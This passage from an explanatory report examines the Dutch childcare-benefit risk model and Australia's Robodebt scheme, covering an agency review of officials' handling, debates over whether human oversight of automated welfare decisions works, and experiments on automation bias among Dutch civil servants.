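| What the file showed | Childcare, model | Childcare, comparison | Rent, model | Rent, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
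| Official asked for information by letter | 448 | 499 | 423 | 12 |
| Official telephoned the applicant or someone else involved | 96 | 77 | 44 | 6 |
| Applicant objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 | 35 | 85 |
| Official flagged the person for future manual handling | 233 | 186 | 214 | 90 |
| Agency entered the person in the fraud register within a year | 17 | 24 | 11 | 10 |

Dienst Toeslagen concluded there was no sign that officials had handled model-selected cases more harshly than others. The largest difference was that officials more often flagged the model's cases for future manual handling. The agency considered this minor because officials seldom asked the people flagged for new evidence afterwards.

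The flags also offer slight evidence that a high score from the model did not keep officials suspicious of people whose applications turned out to be in order. When officials left a childcare benefit unchanged, they flagged only 3 of 100 people the model had selected, against 27 of 100 in the comparison group. When they stopped the benefit, they flagged 91 against 51.

The agency's general conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The agency admits that the rent comparison failed. Officials had checked the people in it shortly before, so they often did no new manual handling and sent only 12 letters. For the childcare comparison, the agency chose equal numbers of stopped, reduced and unchanged benefits in both groups. The sample therefore cannot show whether officials stopped or reduced benefits more often after the model had selected someone, which is the most obvious test of harshness. The comparison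 also left out the label of intent or gross negligence, for which there were no comparison figures. The agency had given that label to 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare applicants selected by the model, or about 12 percent.

The agency also claimed that nationality had played no part in manual handling, because none of the 2,400 files mentioned it. But officials could see nationality on screen, and an official influenced by it was unlikely to record that.

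The study did not judge whether any decision was lawful or proportionate, but its counts suggest a problem common to all the groups. The law required officials to send a reminder, and wait for its deadline to pass, before stopping the benefit of someone who had not fully answered a request for information. Officials stopped the benefit in 100 of the childcare cases from the model. In 88 of those cases the person had not replied fully, and only 6 of these 88 people had received a reminder. In the comparison group, 6 of the 53 people who had not replied fully had received one.

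Above all, both groups consisted of people the agency already considered high-risk. If that label made officials stricter, it could have affected both groups equally, and the study would have found no difference between them. The study therefore cannot show whether automation bias affected the decisions. Experiments with Dutch civil servants test this more directly.

The two professors, a social psychologist and a statistician, supported the report but warned that officials might have treated applicants in every group needlessly harshly. They advised the agency to study the causes of harsh treatment, including work instructions, leadership, and officials' own biases and motivation.

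## How the two scandals are used in arguments about human oversight

People who cite the two scandals disagree about what went wrong. Some say governments took people out of decisions and should put them back. Others, including AI safety advocates, say a person in the loop cannot control these automated systems. A third group, mostly Australian scholars, thinks the software mattered less than the laws, budgets and officials behind it.

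### "Put people back"

The Star's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* (2022) reports that Nathan Kearney, a musician, got a letter in 2016 claiming that he owed thousands of dollars. He suspected a mistake but could not reach anyone in government who would correct it, and his ordeal lasted five years. Many commentators conclude that such systems need human oversight. An article in Crikey called it "criminal" to use complex technologies without human oversight, proper regulation and thought about safety.

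The Royal Commission gives this view some support. Carney notes that it described social security as "a context in which human discretion and judgment is a vital component". It favoured human oversight, but wanted a person to make the final decision only "in some cases".

Robodebt's history counts against the simplest version of the argument, that officials should be put back into the process. Staff raised averaged debts in 2015 and again from 2017 because they followed the same policy as the software. Kearney needed somebody with the authority to obtain his pay records and cancel the debt. An official instructed to send him back to the website would have been little use. In the Dutch case, officials already decided every application that the model selected, so there was no missing human decision to restore.

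Australia has since tried this remedy on another system. The Targeted Compliance Framework automatically cancelled the payments of unemployed people who did not meet its requirements, in ways that did not match the law. In December 2025 the employment department promised that public servants would again be involved in every decision to impose sanctions. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's criticisms, as Carney summarises them, included a weak legal branch, poor coordination between lawyers and policy staff, and inadequate quality checks. These problems can affect human decisions too, because officials who have not been told about a change in the law will keep applying the old one.

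### "A person in the loop is not enough"

Green makes the most thorough case that human reviewers do not protect the public. Green's survey covers 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly lack the ability to oversee software, which all three approaches assume they have.

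Agencies may respond to bans on fully automated decisions by adding a token reviewer, which EU guidance is meant to prevent. Giving reviewers real discretion may not help either. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule risk tools, but frequently to detain people the tools would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

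None of the documents defines "meaningful" involvement. They suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already overrule the system. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the output.

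Green also argues that these policies would do harm even if reviewers were good at the job. The promise of a human check makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and it provides somebody to blame afterwards. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Green puts more of the blame on the chief and the vendors, who had introduced a technology known to be inaccurate on Black faces.

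Green would instead rely on institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing and get public approval, such as from a city council, before using it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. If it needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people should also decide, unless rigorous tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would run those tests first on laypeople and then on practitioners, and would keep monitoring after launch.

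Green does not cite either scandal, though the article's references include Michigan's unemployment system and a Dutch court ruling on a different welfare surveillance system. Anyone who cites Green alongside the two scandals therefore has to make the connection themselves. The scandals fit the charge that human oversight gives false reassurance more easily than the charge that people cannot do the job. The Australian government came close to what Green warns about when it restored a manual step in Robodebt but kept averaging incomes. But neither country's inquiries established that officials with the right rule, enough information and the power to refuse had missed the machine's errors.

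Robodebt also exposes a weakness in Green's remedy. A published justification might have let outside lawyers object to averaging before it harmed anyone. But the department misled Cabinet by leaving averaging out of its plan, and it could have misled the public in the same way. Carney doubts that governments would publish a justification at all, because large automated welfare schemes usually begin as savings measures, which ministers are unlikely to announce, pilot or co-design in advance.

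### From simple sums to advanced AI

AI safety advocates take the argument further in a submission on automated decision-making to the Attorney-General's Department, which was working on the legal framework the Royal Commission had recommended. They argue that a human in the loop is not enough, especially as AI becomes more capable. They say public servants need tools to check AI, just as engineers use precision instruments rather than their eyes to check machined parts.

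The submission calls on the government to announce that it will buy the best "scalable oversight" tools on the market, meaning tools for supervising AI that can keep up as the AI improves. It also calls for an Australian AI Safety Institute, partly to carry out recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission's proposal for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Australia established such an institute in 2026, though Carney says its enforcement powers are unclear.

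Recommendation 17.2 is a good precedent for expert audits, but Robodebt is poor evidence that officials lack advanced tools. Checking one of its debts required only fortnightly pay records and a calculator. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who wrote to the head of her department, recognised the problem without special tools. Her superiors ignored her warning, and they would have ignored one produced with better tools too.

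Some writers make Robodebt sound closer to advanced AI than it was. *Organisational kindness and compassion*, a paper on how organisations treat their clients, calls it "an AI based algorithm". Robodebt was not AI, as Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, told Bushell-Embling (2023) for *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*. Carney thinks even calling it automated decision-making is a stretch, since the government had mostly just removed human investigation from an existing data-matching process.

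In *Robodebt*, Moynihan considers the scheme's lessons more relevant in the age of AI. Some of them are. If a government can go on using a faulty calculation for four years, it can presumably do the same with a model whose faults are harder to find. Robodebt is a reasonable warning about secrecy, pressure to save money and appeals that hardly anyone makes. It provides little evidence about whether an advanced system could defeat an attentive reviewer, because officers, lawyers and tribunal members found the fault in averaging with ordinary skills.

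The Dutch risk model is a closer parallel, since officials could not tell why an application had scored highly. But it was only a points system, and the agency could presumably have shown officials which characteristics had counted most. With a large neural network, an agency might be unable to explain a score reliably even if it wanted to.

### "Not a techno-failure"

Paul Henman, an Australian social policy scholar, states his thesis in the title of a 2025 article, *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots: Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure*. According to Carney, one of the failings Henman points to is an "overly responsive" public service, one too eager to give ministers what they want. The "useful idiots" are the officials who served in it.

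Hannah and Botterill, in *Ignoring harm, saving face*, use evidence given to the Royal Commission to examine how strategic ignorance and the avoidance of knowledge kept Robodebt going. Jacob Priergaard, in a 2025 article that Carney discusses, looks at the budget. The department that delivered welfare could not change welfare policy, which another department controlled. When ministers demanded savings, it could offer only cheaper services or stricter compliance, and Robodebt promised both.

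The culture may not have changed much since. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform in the APS* reports on a study of all 113 agencies of the Australian Public Service in the six months after the Royal Commission's report. A quarter of public servants heard nothing about the report from the head of their department or agency.

The Dutch record fits this explanation at least as well. Officials and judges made the all-or-nothing rule, and it predated the risk model. Maarten Bouwmeester, a scholar of the affair whom Carney cites, attributes failures of control over automated welfare to causes including complicated appeal procedures, a lack of legal aid and political pressure for strict conditions.

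Carney used a thought experiment to test whether Australia's reforms would prevent another Robodebt. One imaginary scheme has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and another uses sophisticated machine learning. Robodebt ended only because courts could rule on a point of law. Without that legal flaw, Carney doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended either scheme under the old rules.

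The new rules are better, but Carney finds gaps at every stage. Citizens might never learn how the scheme worked. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they use software for significant decisions, but not to explain how it works, and cabinet documents remain exempt from freedom of information requests. Few people would appeal. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of Robodebt's wrong decisions reached an external tribunal, or roughly 400 of the 794,000 debts he counts.

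A successful appeal can now have effects beyond the individual case. The president of the new Administrative Review Tribunal can refer systemic problems to ministers, department heads and an advisory council, and the department concerned must report within three months on what it has done. But the department may still not fix the problem. The British government refused to redesign Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, because of the cost, even after adverse findings about how the system treated irregular earnings.

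Carney, in *Carney Public Lecture 2025*, suggests that measures outside the law may deal better with systemic harm.

Technology did make a difference, and Henman's phrase goes too far if it means otherwise. At their pace before Robodebt, officers would have needed about 40 years to raise 794,000 debts. Van den Hengel blames human decisions for the scandal but accepts that automation magnified them. Speed matters more when appeals are rare and slow, because errors accumulate faster than anyone can correct them.

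This reply is weaker in the Dutch case, where officials worked through the selected files by hand. But the model did some harm without them, because a high score was enough to delay a new applicant's payments. That is a counterexample to Carney's argument against letting people appeal a fraud-profiling tool's choice of whom to investigate. He would regulate such tools, but he thinks their choice does no more harm than a human investigator's would.

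### Whether officials defer to machines

Neither scandal provides a clean test of automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants decided a case using a prediction and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust machines more than other advisers, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

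The 605 participants in the first experiment did not. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also found that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The researchers recruited 1,345 civil servants for the third experiment, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became a national affair. The civil servants did not favour the algorithm either, and were no more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. If so, the result is a poor guide to how officials behaved while the risk model was in use.

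The experiments count against the idea that officials give machines special trust. They do not show that officials are good at catching errors, because an official who accepted every bad prediction, whatever its source, would show no automation bias in this design. Green cites many studies in which people rely too much on automated advice, but also one in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors. In some experiments, people also do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Green says that how far such measures can improve human oversight is an open empirical question, though he doubts that they can fully solve the problem.

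Michigan offers a rare comparison of real fraud decisions made with and without staff involvement. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and officials later reviewed its findings. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article by Robert Charette that Green cites, reports the results. MiDAS decided 40,195 cases of fraud by itself, and 85 percent of those decisions were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589 cases, of which 44 percent were wrong. The cases were not randomly assigned, so staff may have handled ones that were easier to get right. Even if their involvement did cut the error rate by half, it still left almost 10,000 false findings of fraud.
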